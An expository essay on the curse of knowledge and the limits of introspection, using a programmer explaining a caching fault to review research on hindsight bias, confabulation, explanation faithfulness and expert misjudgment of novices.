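# The Curse of Knowledge and the Limits of Explaining One's Own Thinking

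## What it takes to explain one's own thinking

The curse of knowledge is people's tendency to overestimate how well others know what they themselves know. Psychologists first studied it as an error in guessing what other people believe, but it also makes explanations worse, because people who overestimate what a listener knows leave out what the listener needs. Explaining one's own thinking is harder still, because people cannot observe all of their thinking and can be wrong about it without noticing. Both problems occur in ordinary exchanges.

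Suppose an online shop is showing some customers yesterday's prices. An experienced programmer scrolls through the log file, where the shop's software records its activity, for about a minute and restarts one component, which corrects the prices. A newcomer to the team asks how she knew what to do. "It looked like a caching problem," she says. A cache stores copies of data so that a program doesn't have to fetch the same data twice, and if nobody refreshes it, it keeps supplying old copies. The newcomer doesn't know this, so her answer won't help him diagnose the problem if he sees a similar log next month.

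The programmer may have been able to tell him much more. Perhaps she had noticed that some replies came back within two milliseconds, too fast for the shop's database to have produced them, and that all of these came from one server. In that case, she had a good account of her thinking but passed on very little of it. The problem was a gap between her account and what the newcomer could follow, which we can call a listener gap. Or perhaps she recognized caching in the log the way one recognizes a face, and could report nothing beyond her six words. The problem was then a gap between her thinking and her own account of it, which we can call an access gap. The newcomer hears the same sentence in both cases, but a better idea of what he knows would help her close only a listener gap.

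### The listener gap

Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein (2016), in *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*, describe the curse of knowledge as difficulty ignoring what one knows when taking the perspective of someone less informed. They distinguish it from plain egocentrism, the habit of assuming that everyone shares one's own view. An egocentric person would overestimate how many people share her ignorance as well as her knowledge. In the research they review, young children who know what is inside a toy tend to think that others know it too, but children who don't know do not make the mistake of assuming that others are also ignorant.

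The linguist Steven Pinker blames the curse for most opaque writing. In a lecture reported in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Curse of Knowledge*, he says writers leave their jargon unexplained, skip steps that seem too obvious to mention, and omit concrete details that they can picture but the reader cannot. The programmer did all three in six words. She used "caching" without explaining it, left out every step between the log and her conclusion, and pointed to no line in the file.

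She may also have walked away thinking she had explained herself. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, observe that the curse makes expertise harder to convey and the need to convey it less apparent to the expert. An explainer who believes the listener already knows has no reason to slow down or ask a question, as she could if she felt herself struggling.

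Experts sometimes make the opposite mistake to the curse of knowledge and underestimate what laypeople know. *Is underestimation less detrimental than overestimation?* (Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl, 2007) points out that this happens especially when something reminds experts of their status and they start to think of fairly common knowledge as known only to experts. A programmer in that frame of mind would explain to the newcomer what a server is, and the newcomer would learn little because he already knows.

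### Where the idea and the name came from

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, starts with a problem in how people understand history. Once they hear how an episode ended, they tend to see the ending as more or less inevitable, which Fischhoff called "creeping determinism". The work was part of his doctoral dissertation. In *Hindsight bias*, he says that an essay by the psychologist Paul Meehl inspired it and that Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor influenced it. Wohlstetter examined how critics blamed commanders after the attack for missing signals that had been hard to pick out beforehand.

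Fischhoff found that people who knew an outcome could not recover the judgment they would have made without knowing it. This failure to "empathize with ourselves in a more ignorant state" had a parallel in judgments about others, as his informed participants also credited uninformed people with too much foresight. The second finding is an example of the curse of knowledge, though Fischhoff did not use the phrase.

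Attempts to repeat his study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, published in 2021 with 890 participants, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The evidence for the bias extends beyond that one paper. Ghrear and colleagues reviewed work with many other tasks and in several cultures, and they call the bias robust and widespread.

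The term "curse of knowledge" dates from a 1989 paper by Camerer and colleagues, who credit it to Robin Hogarth in a footnote. They were writing for economists, whose theories assumed that a better-informed trader can work out what a less-informed one will think, and so can only gain from knowing more. The paper's trading experiments with students contradicted this assumption. Knowledge is called a "curse" because people who cannot set private information aside may lose money by having it.

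Hindsight bias distorts a person's view of what she knew or would have expected before learning an outcome, while the curse of knowledge distorts her view of what people who haven't learned it know. Some authors, including Ghrear and colleagues, use the two terms interchangeably because both errors come from difficulty setting aside what one now knows.

When people explain their own thinking, the curse of knowledge widens the listener gap, and hindsight can widen the access gap. Once Fischhoff's participants knew how the story ended, they also changed their minds about which facts in it mattered, and believed they would have weighed the facts that way all along. The programmer runs the same risk. Suppose she opened the file with a hunch from a similar fault last spring. Now that she knows the cache was at fault, the two-millisecond replies look like the obvious clue, and she may sincerely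 remember having started from them.

### The access gap

Introspection means learning about one's own mental or computational states from the inside rather than by watching one's own behaviour. Someone who discovers that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has not introspected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) sets out three minimal conditions that few philosophers would reject. The process must aim at judgments about the mind rather than the outside world, concern only one's own mind, and concern what is happening now or has just happened.

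The condition about time is easy to overlook, and it rules out a lot. If the newcomer asks his question after lunch, the programmer can no longer answer it by introspection. She has to rely on her memory of her thinking and on what she can infer from having restarted only that component. Her account may still be right, but it is partly a reconstruction, and a colleague who had watched her could have made some of the same inferences.

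Introspection also doesn't reach everything happening in the mind at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no major contemporary philosopher believes that it does, and a standard example of what people can't observe in themselves is the early stages of vision. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson went further, holding that people can know their attitudes and present sensations with near certainty but have no such access to the processes that produced them. On that view, the programmer knows that she suspects the cache but has to work out why, much as an observer would. The evidence for this position is still disputed, but one doesn't have to accept all of it to see that such a gap in access is possible.

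People who don't know why they did something sometimes give a false explanation without realizing they made it up. This is called confabulation, and it differs from lying because the person is sincere. *Stranger than Fiction*, an essay on everyday confabulation, connects it with self-image. People like to see themselves as competent agents who choose for good reasons, so they prefer an articulate, plausible answer to "I don't know". A senior programmer explaining her work to a newcomer has the same motive.

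Philosophers disagree over whether confabulation involves a fault. William Hirstein's definition requires that the speaker should have known better, meaning that she would have noticed how poorly grounded her claim was if her brain had been working properly. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* objects that this condition is too strict, because nobody can have a duty to know what she could not learn through introspection or reflection. The objection looks right for healthy people explaining ordinary choices, and it means that someone can be honest and careful and still be wrong about herself.

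### Faithful and usable

A self-explanation is an account that a person or system gives of how it reached its own judgment or output. It can go well or badly in two respects. The term for one of them, faithfulness, comes from research on language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, asked their field to treat faithfulness as a criterion separate from other virtues of an explanation. By the usual definition, given in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), an explanation is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model". The same definition applies to people, with "person" in place of "underlying model".

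An explanation can be faithful even if the reasoning it describes is wrong. If the programmer had blamed the cache because it was a Friday and she thinks caches break on Fridays, a faithful explanation would have to mention Friday. Jacovi and Goldberg argue for judging faithfulness by degree, because a yes-or-no standard may set a bar that no explanation can realistically clear. That seems sensible for people too, since no account of a minute's thought could include everything that went on in it.

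The other respect is whether the listener can use the explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call an explanation actionable if it helps people to make informed decisions and take concrete steps. They note that an explanation may describe a decision process accurately and still be too technical for the people who need it. "The latencies on node three were off" could state exactly what the programmer noticed without helping the newcomer understand it. An explanation can also be faithful and seem clear, yet mislead. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), this sort of failure depends on how well the user understands the reasoning process that the explanation describes. If the programmer truthfully says that she "looked at the response times", the newcomer may conclude that she checked them one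 by one, when she had immediately noticed two that stood out.

The more contentious case is an explanation that is usable but not faithful. Suppose the programmer cannot say how she found the fault and instead gives a newcomer a short lesson: look for replies that are too fast for the database, then see whether they share a server. The newcomer can apply this next month, and it may well work, but it is not how she found the fault. Herrewijnen and colleagues would object to calling the lesson usable, because they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Yet they also recommend treating a language model's self-explanations as arguments for people to weigh, not as accounts of how the model reached its conclusion. Whether these positions are compatible depends on what the listener wants to do. A newcomer who wants to find faults needs a method that works, even if the programmer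 did not use it. A manager deciding whether to trust her next snap diagnosis needs to know how she really makes them, and the lesson would mislead him about that.

### A test that tells the gaps apart

To find out which gap made an explanation fail, someone can tell the explainer exactly what the listener lacks. Asking her to put herself in his place is not enough, because people are poor at working out what others are thinking even when they try very hard, as Pinker said in a lecture reported by the Association for Psychological Science. The programmer would be told that her listener does not know what a cache is, has no idea how long a database normally takes to reply, and did not see which lines she was reading. If she then gives an explanation that works, the problem was her picture of the listener. If she can still say only that it looked wrong, she may lack access to her own thinking.

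*Can Experts Benefit from Information about a Layperson's Knowledge* (Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl, 2004) came close to running the first half of this test. Advanced computer science students answered laypeople's questions through a text-only helpdesk. When the experts could see an accurate summary of what their client knew, the clients learned more and wrote back with about half as many questions. A summary drawn at random from other clients brought no benefit, so the experts needed the information itself, not just a reminder to be considerate. A good part of the trouble therefore comes from the listener gap.

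Even with accurate summaries, the clients' answers afterwards averaged about two points out of three, which meant "roughly correct". An access gap cannot explain the missing point, because the questions were about things like why a browser prints only one part of a page, not the experts' own thinking. The summaries covered only the client's general level and two technical terms, so the experts still didn't know exactly what each client lacked.

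An explanation that still fails may also fail for more ordinary reasons. Wittwer and colleagues note that the expert may write badly, be short of time, face a difficult task of explanation, or be deliberately obscure to show how exclusive her knowledge is. The programmer should therefore have enough time and no reason to impress anyone before we conclude that she lacks access to her thinking.

Judging whether an explanation has succeeded also takes care. The newcomer's nod is weak evidence. Studies cited by Herrewijnen and colleagues found that people often find a language model's explanation of its own answer persuasive even when the answer is wrong, and there is little reason to think a confident colleague's explanation would be less persuasive. How well the newcomer handles the next log is a better measure. But the ready-made lesson on caches would pass that test too, so passing it shows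 that the listener gap has closed without showing whether the explanation matched the colleague's actual thinking.

To settle that, someone has to compare the account with other evidence about the process, but nobody can observe the process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same problem for language models, where researchers rely on indirect measures that rest on different assumptions and can disagree. One common measure is to remove the clue that the explanation names and see whether the verdict changes. A colleague could test the programmer this way by giving her a copy of the log in which every fast reply has an ordinary response time. If she still blames the cache, the fast replies were probably not what convinced her, although it is also possible that they did convince her the first time and that she found different evidence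 in the altered log.

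## How knowing something distorts estimates of what others know

To decide what to tell the newcomer, the programmer has to guess what he already knows. In conversation she makes this guess without noticing and nobody records it, so researchers have studied simpler situations. They tell some people a fact, ask them to predict what people who don't know it will say or do, and compare the predictions with what those people actually say or do.

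### A formula for the bias

Camerer and colleagues put the curse of knowledge into a formula. In their setup, people have to forecast a quantity X, such as a company's earnings per share. An uninformed forecaster has a set of information, I₀, and an informed one has I₁, which contains everything in I₀ and more. E(X | I₀) is the best forecast of X from I₀, and E(X | I₁) is the best forecast from I₁. The informed person has to forecast the uninformed person's forecast, and the best way to do so is written E[E(X | I₀) | I₁].

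A theorem of probability, the law of iterated expectations, gives the correct answer:

E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = E(X | I₀)

Her estimate of his forecast should equal his forecast. She has all of his information, so she can work out what he will conclude from it. Her extra information can't have influenced him, so it shouldn't influence her estimate.

A person under the curse of knowledge gives an estimate somewhere between his forecast and her own:

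E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀)

The bias weight, w, is 0 if she sets her extra information aside completely and 1 if she assumes that he knows everything she knows. An experimenter can calculate it by taking the difference between her estimate of his forecast and his actual forecast, then dividing by the difference between her own forecast and his.

In an invented example, readers of a company's published report forecast earnings of $2.00 a share, and the company earns $3.00. A woman who has seen both the report and the result guesses that the readers forecast $2.40. Her estimate has moved 40 cents out of a possible dollar, so her bias weight, w, is 0.4. If the company had earned $1.00 and her bias weight were the same, she would have guessed $1.60. The curse can therefore push an estimate up or down, depending on whether the actual result is above or below the forecast.

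The law holds exactly only if the informed person can work out the uninformed forecast exactly, which real people can't do. Someone who is unsure how readers will interpret a report might sensibly treat the result as a clue to their forecast, since forecasters are often partly right. So a w above 0 doesn't by itself prove that she reasoned badly. It also matters whether people who haven't seen the result lean the same way when they make the same guess, and Camerer and colleagues checked this.

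### The earnings experiment

Fifty-one students at the Wharton School, a business school in Pennsylvania, first predicted the 1980 earnings of eight real but little-known companies from reports that ended in 1979. They earned a dollar for every prediction within 10 percent of the actual figure. Their average prediction for each company became the uninformed forecast.

Other students then received the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in and estimated what the first group had predicted. At the University of Chicago, 32 business students did this individually, again for a dollar per accurate estimate. Nineteen made their eight estimates without feedback, while the other thirteen learned after each estimate what the first group had predicted.

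Eighteen more Wharton students traded in two markets of nine people each. They bought and sold an asset that paid its holder the first group's average prediction, so a trader who overestimated that prediction would tend to pay too much. The traders also wrote down their estimates before, between and after two four-minute trading periods, and earned 25 cents for each accurate estimate.

Prices and estimates generally fell between the uninformed forecast and the actual earnings. The paper uses one of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, to show how this could happen. The company earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would probably matter less in 1980. A student who knows the 1980 result can add 30 cents to $3.37 and conclude that any careful reader would have expected about $3.67. A reader who doesn't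 know the result has no reason to single out the sentence about the acquisition.

To check that the task itself was fair, the experimenters asked another 31 Chicago students to guess the first group's predictions without telling them the actual earnings. Their guesses scattered around the correct values without bias in either direction. The reports alone were enough for an unbiased guess, so the other participants' bias came from knowing the earnings.

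Telling people what the first group had actually predicted made no reliable difference. This is weak evidence that such feedback cannot work, because only thirteen people received it and each had at most seven corrections to learn from before the last estimate. The evidence on payment is even weaker. Camerer and colleagues conclude that incentives do not reduce the bias. They found the bias in people who were paid for accuracy, but they had no unpaid group to show whether it would have been larger without payment.

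After trading, the traders' estimates showed about half as much bias as those of the students who worked alone, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The less biased traders seem to have led the others. They made slightly more than their share of the bids and offers, and when the experimenters later asked traders to rank their own accuracy, the rankings matched the real ones fairly well. Someone explaining an idea doesn't get this kind of correction from people who better understand what her listener knows.

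The bias can benefit people who know less. Camerer and colleagues point out that a seller who forgets that buyers can't see a defect may lower the price to reflect it, giving buyers a fairer deal than they would get from a seller who used that private knowledge to charge more.

### Paying for harmful knowledge

If people realized that learning a fact would distort their estimates, they could avoid learning it or ask someone who didn't know it. In *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006) tested whether people recognize this distortion.

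In their first experiment, fourteen students had up to ten minutes to solve a puzzle, and 99 others predicted how long one of these solvers would take. The solvers spent an average of 422 seconds, counting those who never finished. Predictors who had not seen the solution guessed 281 seconds, and those who had seen it guessed 216. Another 53 students then chose which kind of predictor their own pay would depend on. They expected the informed predictors to earn more, about $3.43 against $2.77, and 33 chose an informed one. The informed predictors actually earned a little less, an average of $1.46 against $1.77. The 33 to 20 split could be chance, so the students' earnings forecasts are better evidence that they misjudged the value of the information.

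The next experiment measured this distortion. Sixty-six students watched clips that flickered between two photographs that were identical except for a detail such as a helicopter's shadow. Only 20 percent of those who watched without a hint spotted the change. Students without a hint guessed that 30 percent of their uninformed classmates would spot it. When the same students were given a hint for a different clip, they guessed that 58 percent of uninformed classmates would spot the change.

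For one clip, each of the 66 students could give up a 50-cent bonus to open an envelope containing the answer. The 19 who opened it guessed 55 percent on average, and none came close enough to the truth to earn anything. The 47 who left it shut guessed 35 percent and earned $1.49 on average.

Thirteen students found the change without a hint, and they guessed that 63 percent of their classmates would find it too. That was slightly higher than the guess from students who were given the answer. The search apparently didn't remind them how hard the change was to find, perhaps because they took themselves to be typical. An explainer like the programmer, who found the fault in the log herself, may therefore still overestimate how obvious it was.

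Experience improved people's choices somewhat. In a third experiment, 59 students chose over six rounds whether their pay would depend on the guesses of an informed or an uninformed guesser from the photograph study. Choosing the informed one cost ten cents. From the third round on, the experimenters also revealed after each choice how many people had spotted the change. The share who chose an informed guesser rose from 22 percent in the first round to 37 percent in the second, then fell to 19 percent by the sixth. The students learned whose guesses to trust, but the experiment didn't test whether their own guesses would have improved.

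Loewenstein and colleagues warn against applying their results to every kind of knowledge. They used puzzles whose solutions look obvious once seen. With trivia questions, the effect can reverse, because people who find an answer surprising infer that few others will know it. Any explanation of the curse has to account for this difference.

### Suppression and fluency

One proposed cause is a failure to suppress one's own knowledge. On this account, a person starts from what she knows and adjusts towards the other person's view, but the adjustment takes effort and she stops too soon. Any knowledge should then bias her, however strange, and the bias should be worse in people who find it hard to suppress a thought. Age differences fit this account. In their 2016 review, Ghrear and colleagues describe a study of people aged 3 to 95 in which preschool children and older adults were more biased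 than older children and younger adults.

The other proposed cause is fluency misattribution, in which people assume that others know something because it comes easily to their own mind. The programmer has dealt with caches for years, so the word occurs to her at once, and she wrongly takes this as a sign that the word is common. If this is the cause, the size of the bias should depend on how easily the knowledge comes to mind. A fact that still feels odd after she has learned it should cause little bias.

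The two accounts imply different results for unfamiliar facts, so they can be tested against each other. In *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021) describe two experiments in which children estimated how many of their peers would know the answers to factual questions. Some children had learned familiar answers and others had learned unfamiliar answers to the same questions. Only the familiar answers biased the children's estimates.

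All of these children had new knowledge to suppress, so difficulty suppressing it cannot be the whole explanation. But the result doesn't show that fluency is the cause. An unfamiliar answer is good evidence that a question is hard, as Loewenstein and colleagues say of trivia, and a child could reason from that evidence without relying on any feeling of ease. An unfamiliar answer may also make a weaker impression and so take less effort to suppress.

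### Forty trivia questions

In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) followed adults as they learned. Tullis and Feder knew how hard each of their forty trivia questions was for people without training because 100 other students had already answered them. On average, 44 percent of those students answered a question correctly. Participants in the four experiments estimated the percentage of students who had answered each question correctly.

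The paper separately measures two ways an estimator can go wrong. Calibration is the average estimate minus the true average, so a positive figure means the estimator thinks people know more than they do. Resolution is the correlation between the estimates and the true percentages, which shows how well the estimator tells easy questions from hard ones.

The curse of knowledge, as the term is normally used, is a fault of calibration. Suppose 20 percent of novices can answer one question, 50 percent a second and 80 percent a third. Estimates of 40, 70 and 100 percent are poorly calibrated because they are all 20 points too high, but their resolution is perfect because they rise exactly in step with the true figures. Estimates of 80, 50 and 20 percent are perfectly calibrated because their average is right, but they put the questions in reverse order. A teacher whose estimates are all too high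 explains too little of everything. If she gets the order wrong instead, she spends her time on the wrong topics.

| Experiment | People analysed | What the experimenters did | Calibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 131 | Three rounds of answering, seeing the right answer, then estimating | Overestimate grew from 9 to 12 points | Fell from 0.55 to 0.49 |
| 2 | 131 | The same, but with right answers for only half the questions | Worsened only where people saw the answers | Fell for both halves |
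| 3 | 130 | Nobody had to answer before estimating, and half the questions came with answers | Stable over rounds, but higher with answers | Stable over rounds, but better with answers |
| 4 | 352 | People studied each answer up to three times, then answered either before or after estimating | Worsened with study, slightly more for those who answered first | The same in both groups, 0.48 and 0.47 |

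In the second and third experiments, people who saw the answer to a question thought more novices would know it, but they were also better at telling which questions novices would find hard. Similarly, the programmer can probably see that cache faults are harder to grasp than a full disk, but she may still overestimate how many newcomers understand either.

The overestimates changed little over the rounds. In the first experiment, participants went from answering 43 percent of the questions to 88 percent, while their overestimate grew by only about three points. Their estimates were already nine points too high in the first round, when they had seen each answer just once.

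To find out why resolution suffered, Tullis and Feder looked at people's own experience with each question, meaning whether they could answer it and how long they took. They calculated how well this experience predicted the question's real difficulty for novices, and how closely people's estimates followed it. A person who has just memorized the answer to a hard question can reply at once, so her speed no longer predicts much about how others will do. If she can't suppress her knowledge, her estimates should keep following her experience anyway.

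In the first experiment, by contrast, people relied too much on their own experience at the start, but cut back on it faster than its value fell. Their estimates got worse because they had nothing better to base them on. Tullis and Feder conclude that the main problem is a lack of good information about novices. They also reject fluency as the cause, because people gave less weight to their own quick answers as those answers became less informative.

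This conclusion applies only to resolution. Tullis and Feder say that their data can't separate the possible causes of poor calibration, so suppression and fluency both remain possible explanations for the overestimate that gave the curse its name.

Tullis and Feder's fourth experiment also fits the suppression account better than their conclusion suggests. People who answered first gave their own experience a weight of 0.55 in their estimates, though its value as a guide was only 0.34. Those who answered afterwards gave it a weight of 0.48, against a value of 0.35. Tullis and Feder stress that this lighter reliance did not improve resolution. But both groups still relied on their own experience far more than its value justified, so the experiment can't show what would happen if people stopped over-relying on it.

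These students also differed from a real expert in that they could remember learning the answers a few minutes earlier, which made it easy to see that untrained people wouldn't know them. The programmer probably can't remember when she learned what a cache is. Tullis and Feder expect people who have forgotten where their knowledge came from to be more biased, but they did not test this.

### Vicki and her violin

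In a 2007 paper, the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom tested adults with a false-belief task, in which a participant has to predict what someone who holds a belief that is no longer true will do. Young children often fail such tasks and adults normally find them easy, so Birch and Bloom asked adults to answer in percentages, hoping to detect a slight bias.

In their story, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play. While she is away, her sister moves the violin to another container and rearranges all four, so that the red one now stands where the blue one used to be. One group of participants learns only that the violin is in a different container, a second learns that it is in the red one, and a third learns that it is in the purple one, which stands somewhere else. Participants then estimate the chance that Vicki will look first in each container.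 Since Vicki doesn't know that her sister moved the violin, all three groups should give the same answers.

Samuel (2022) reports in *A curse of knowledge or a curse of uncertainty?* that people who didn't know where the violin was put the chance of Vicki looking in the red container at 23 percent, while those who knew it was in there put it at 34 percent. For the blue container, where Vicki had left the violin, the first group's estimate was over 70 percent and the second group's was 59. Knowing that the violin was in the purple container made no reliable difference. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge biases adults when they can also think of a reason why Vicki might act on it, which in this case was that the red container stood where the blue one had been. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues count this as evidence for fluency, because knowing the violin's location biased estimates only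 when Vicki had a plausible reason to look there.

Other researchers have had mixed results. Samuel lists three papers, from 2008, 2013 and 2018, that reported the effect with similar tasks. For a different view, he cites Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, who published seven experiments on the question in 2014.

Attempts to repeat the original study have failed. In *Replication of study 'The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs'*, Abutto (2023) repeated it online and analyzed responses from 374 people, more than twice the original number. People who knew that the violin was in the red container gave that container 24.0 percent, against 20.5 percent for those who did not know, a difference that could easily be chance. Judging by its published form, this was a student project without peer review. Abutto also reports two earlier failures, by Bridgers with 225 people and by Borchers with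 73. *The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning About False Beliefs*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one failed attempt from a 2023 collection of student projects, which may be one that Abutto describes.

These failures don't rule out a smaller effect. Abutto calculated that a study of the planned size had only about a 60 percent chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. All four studies found a difference in the same direction, of 11 points in the original and about 5, 4 and 3.5 in the replications. Abutto's pooled estimate is 4.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.4 to 8.5. The figure for Bridgers is uncertain because Abutto had to reconstruct it from incomplete information with the help of ChatGPT. Pooling only the three replications in the same way gives a difference of about 3.9 points, with an interval from almost exactly zero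 to 7.7. Any real effect is probably well under half the size that Birch and Bloom reported.

The answers for the blue container raise a more serious doubt. In the original study, people who knew where the violin was gave the blue container a lower probability than people who didn't. In Abutto's study, those who knew gave it a higher probability, 65.7 percent against 59.5, so if anything they predicted Vicki's choice better. That difference could be chance too, but it doesn't fit the idea that knowledge drew people away from her point of view.

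The people who did not know where the violin was may have had a bias of their own. In Abutto's study, they gave about a 20 percent chance that Vicki would look in the green or purple container, where she had no reason to look, while the people who knew it was in the red one gave about 10 percent. Samuel found something similar with a story about a man looking for a ball. Participants who learned only that the ball was in a different box gave higher chances to the boxes the story had never mentioned. If uncertainty spreads people's answers out like this, the uninformed group is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of knowledge.

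The effect is much clearer in young children. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues gave a four-box version of the task to 230 children aged three to six. By their estimate, three-year-olds had a 26 percent chance of passing when they knew the object's new location, about the same as guessing, and a 58 percent chance when they knew only that it had moved. Knowing the new location made no significant difference for older children. The children who failed after learning the new location mostly pointed to it, which suggests that their knowledge misled them. The study doesn't show why; three-year-olds may be unable to stop themselves from pointing to where the object is, or the new location may seem obvious to them.

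The evidence for a curse of knowledge in adults is therefore strong when they estimate how many others will know a fact, solve a puzzle or foresee a result. In the earnings, photograph and trivia experiments, knowledge biased these estimates towards what the estimator knew. Similar errors appear when experts forecast how quickly novices will learn and when people who tap out a tune expect listeners to recognize it. The evidence is weak when adults predict where someone with a false belief will look. The programmer makes the first kind of judgment when she estimates how likely a newcomer is to know what a cache is.

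### What reduces the bias

Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to help. Ghrear and colleagues' 2016 review and Tullis and Feder both cite work in which the bias persisted after an explicit warning. Tullis and Feder also cite a 2020 study in which telling people to focus on the other person's perspective didn't help either. This makes sense if people lack information about others, because after a warning they know that their estimate is probably too high, but not by how much or which parts to change.

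Tullis and Feder cite a 1995 study of accounting decisions in which financial rewards for ignoring one's own knowledge, and penalties for failing to, also did not reduce the bias. That study is more direct evidence about payment than the earnings experiment. Together they suggest that carelessness isn't the main cause, since people who were merely careless should improve when they are paid to be accurate.

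The results on feedback look contradictory because the experiments gave people different kinds of information. In the trivia experiments, feedback was the right answer to the question, which gave people more of the knowledge that was biasing them. In the earnings experiment, it was what the uninformed group had actually predicted. This kind ought to help, but it didn't help the thirteen students who received it. Those students also had to apply what they learned about one company to another, and actual earnings were above the uninformed forecast for some companies and below it for others, so a student who learned that her last guess was too high would have been wrong to lower the next one automatically.

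More recent work is more encouraging. In *Targeting cognitive biases to improve social cognition and social emotional health*, Birch, Stewardson and colleagues (2025) say that feedback about other people's perspectives appears particularly effective at reducing this kind of bias in adults. This is an opinion article, and the only support it cites for this point is a 2021 paper by Damen and colleagues. Birch and colleagues also cite training sessions of 30 to 60 minutes that reduced people's biases for at least two or three months, but this evidence is about cognitive biases in general, and they don't claim that the sessions reduced the curse of knowledge.

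The order in which people answer and estimate may also matter. When participants in the trivia experiments did not have to produce an answer before estimating, further exposure to the answers no longer made their estimates worse. Tullis and Feder suggest that answering draws people's attention to their own ability. They advise caution because this comparison is between separate experiments, and because estimating first improved calibration only slightly in the fourth experiment, which compared the two orders directly. Before working out what is causing a fault, an explainer could still ask herself what a newcomer would know about it, though in practice she will often have found the cause before anyone asks her to explain.

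The programmer could also leave the estimate to somebody else. In both the puzzle and the photograph experiments, people who didn't have the solution made better predictions than people who did, so another newcomer may be a better judge than she is of whether her six words are enough. Experts might not think of this because it seems natural to ask whoever knows most, as the students did when they chose informed guessers.

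The most direct remedy is information about the particular listener. Tullis and Feder cite two older studies in which people predicted others' knowledge much more accurately once they had good evidence about those individuals' experience. The helpdesk study by Wittwer and colleagues showed that such information also improves explanations. The programmer could get part of this information before she starts to explain by asking the newcomer what he thinks a cache does.

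## How experts misjudge what a novice needs to be told

Suppose the programmer skips the question about caches and starts explaining. Her guess about what the newcomer knows will affect how fast she goes, which steps she leaves out, which words she doesn't define, and whether she talks about this one server or about caches in general. If she overestimates what the newcomer knows, she can go wrong in any of these ways, and correcting one won't correct the others, so she might define every word and still go too fast.

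### How long a novice will take

Hinds (1999), in *The curse of expertise*, asked experts, intermediate users and novices to predict how long novices would take to complete a complex task. According to a blog post by OpenSesame, a company that sells online courses, the task was learning to save and erase voicemail messages on a mobile phone, then a fairly new device. People with more expertise made worse predictions because they underestimated how long novices would take.

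People underestimate how long most tasks will take, so an underestimate alone is little evidence about the effect of expertise. The difference between the groups is more informative, but people who become experts may have learned unusually quickly and may judge novices by their own experience. Hinds therefore ran a second study in which she manipulated expertise instead of relying on the experience people arrived with. Those with more expertise again made worse predictions. This is good evidence that expertise itself causes the error, although people gain little expertise during an experiment compared with a programmer's ten years.

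Hinds also tried to improve people's predictions by asking some to recall learning the task themselves and giving others a list of problems that beginners commonly have. Neither method worked. The first may have failed because people recalling how they learned a skill already know how it turned out, and hindsight can make the learning seem easier than it was.

The list's failure is more puzzling, because the list gave experts information about novices, which is presumably what they lack. OpenSesame reports a detail from the study that may explain why it failed. When asked to break the task into steps, experts listed as many as beginners did. They hadn't forgotten any steps, but they misjudged how hard each one would be. From a list of common problems, an expert can learn that beginners get lost in the phone's menu but not for how long, so she may imagine five seconds when they are lost for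 five minutes.

Hinds suggests that people with an intermediate level of expertise may be the best judges. Unlike complete novices, they know where the difficulties are, and they ran into them recently. To estimate how long the newcomer will need to learn to read the log, the programmer might do better to ask a colleague who joined six months ago than to trust her own judgment.

### The distance between explainer and listener

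An expert who can list every step when asked may still leave some out when she explains. LessWrong's *inferential distance* defines the term as the number of steps or concepts that one person has to share with another before she can get her point across. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people systematically underestimate this number. They explain only the last step or two of an argument when the listener needed them to start much further back.

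Distance in this sense depends on the listener as well as the topic. LessWrong gives the example of a physicist who has never heard of evolution. Explaining the evidence for it would be easy, because the physicist already accepts a great deal about what counts as evidence and what makes one explanation better than another. Someone without that background would need to have those things explained first.

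The programmer's case has a chain short enough to write out. Suppose she says, "The replies from server three are too fast, so their prices are wrong." This is true, and to the newcomer it sounds absurd. Her full reasoning goes like this:

1. The database holds the current prices.
2. The database needs at least 20 milliseconds to reply.
3. Some replies from server three took two milliseconds, so they didn't come from the database.
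4. The only other source of prices is the cache, which holds copies.
5. Nobody has refreshed the copies since yesterday.
6. So the fast replies contain yesterday's prices.

Suppose the newcomer knows or can see all of this except the second step. He doesn't know how long a database takes, but he believes that fast computers are healthy and slow ones are in trouble. He uses this belief in place of the missing step and reaches the opposite conclusion, that server three is the one that works and the fault must be somewhere among the slower replies. He may now doubt the programmer's judgment as well as her explanation. Her explanation seems obvious to her, so she may attribute his resistance to stubbornness.

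Long chains make small errors about the listener much worse. Suppose that a newcomer has an 80 percent chance of knowing any one step, and that the programmer, whose bias weight w is 0.5, puts it at 90 percent. If the steps are independent, the chance that he knows all of them is the chance for one step multiplied by itself once for each further step:

| Steps in the chain | Real chance that he knows them all | Her estimate |
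|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% |

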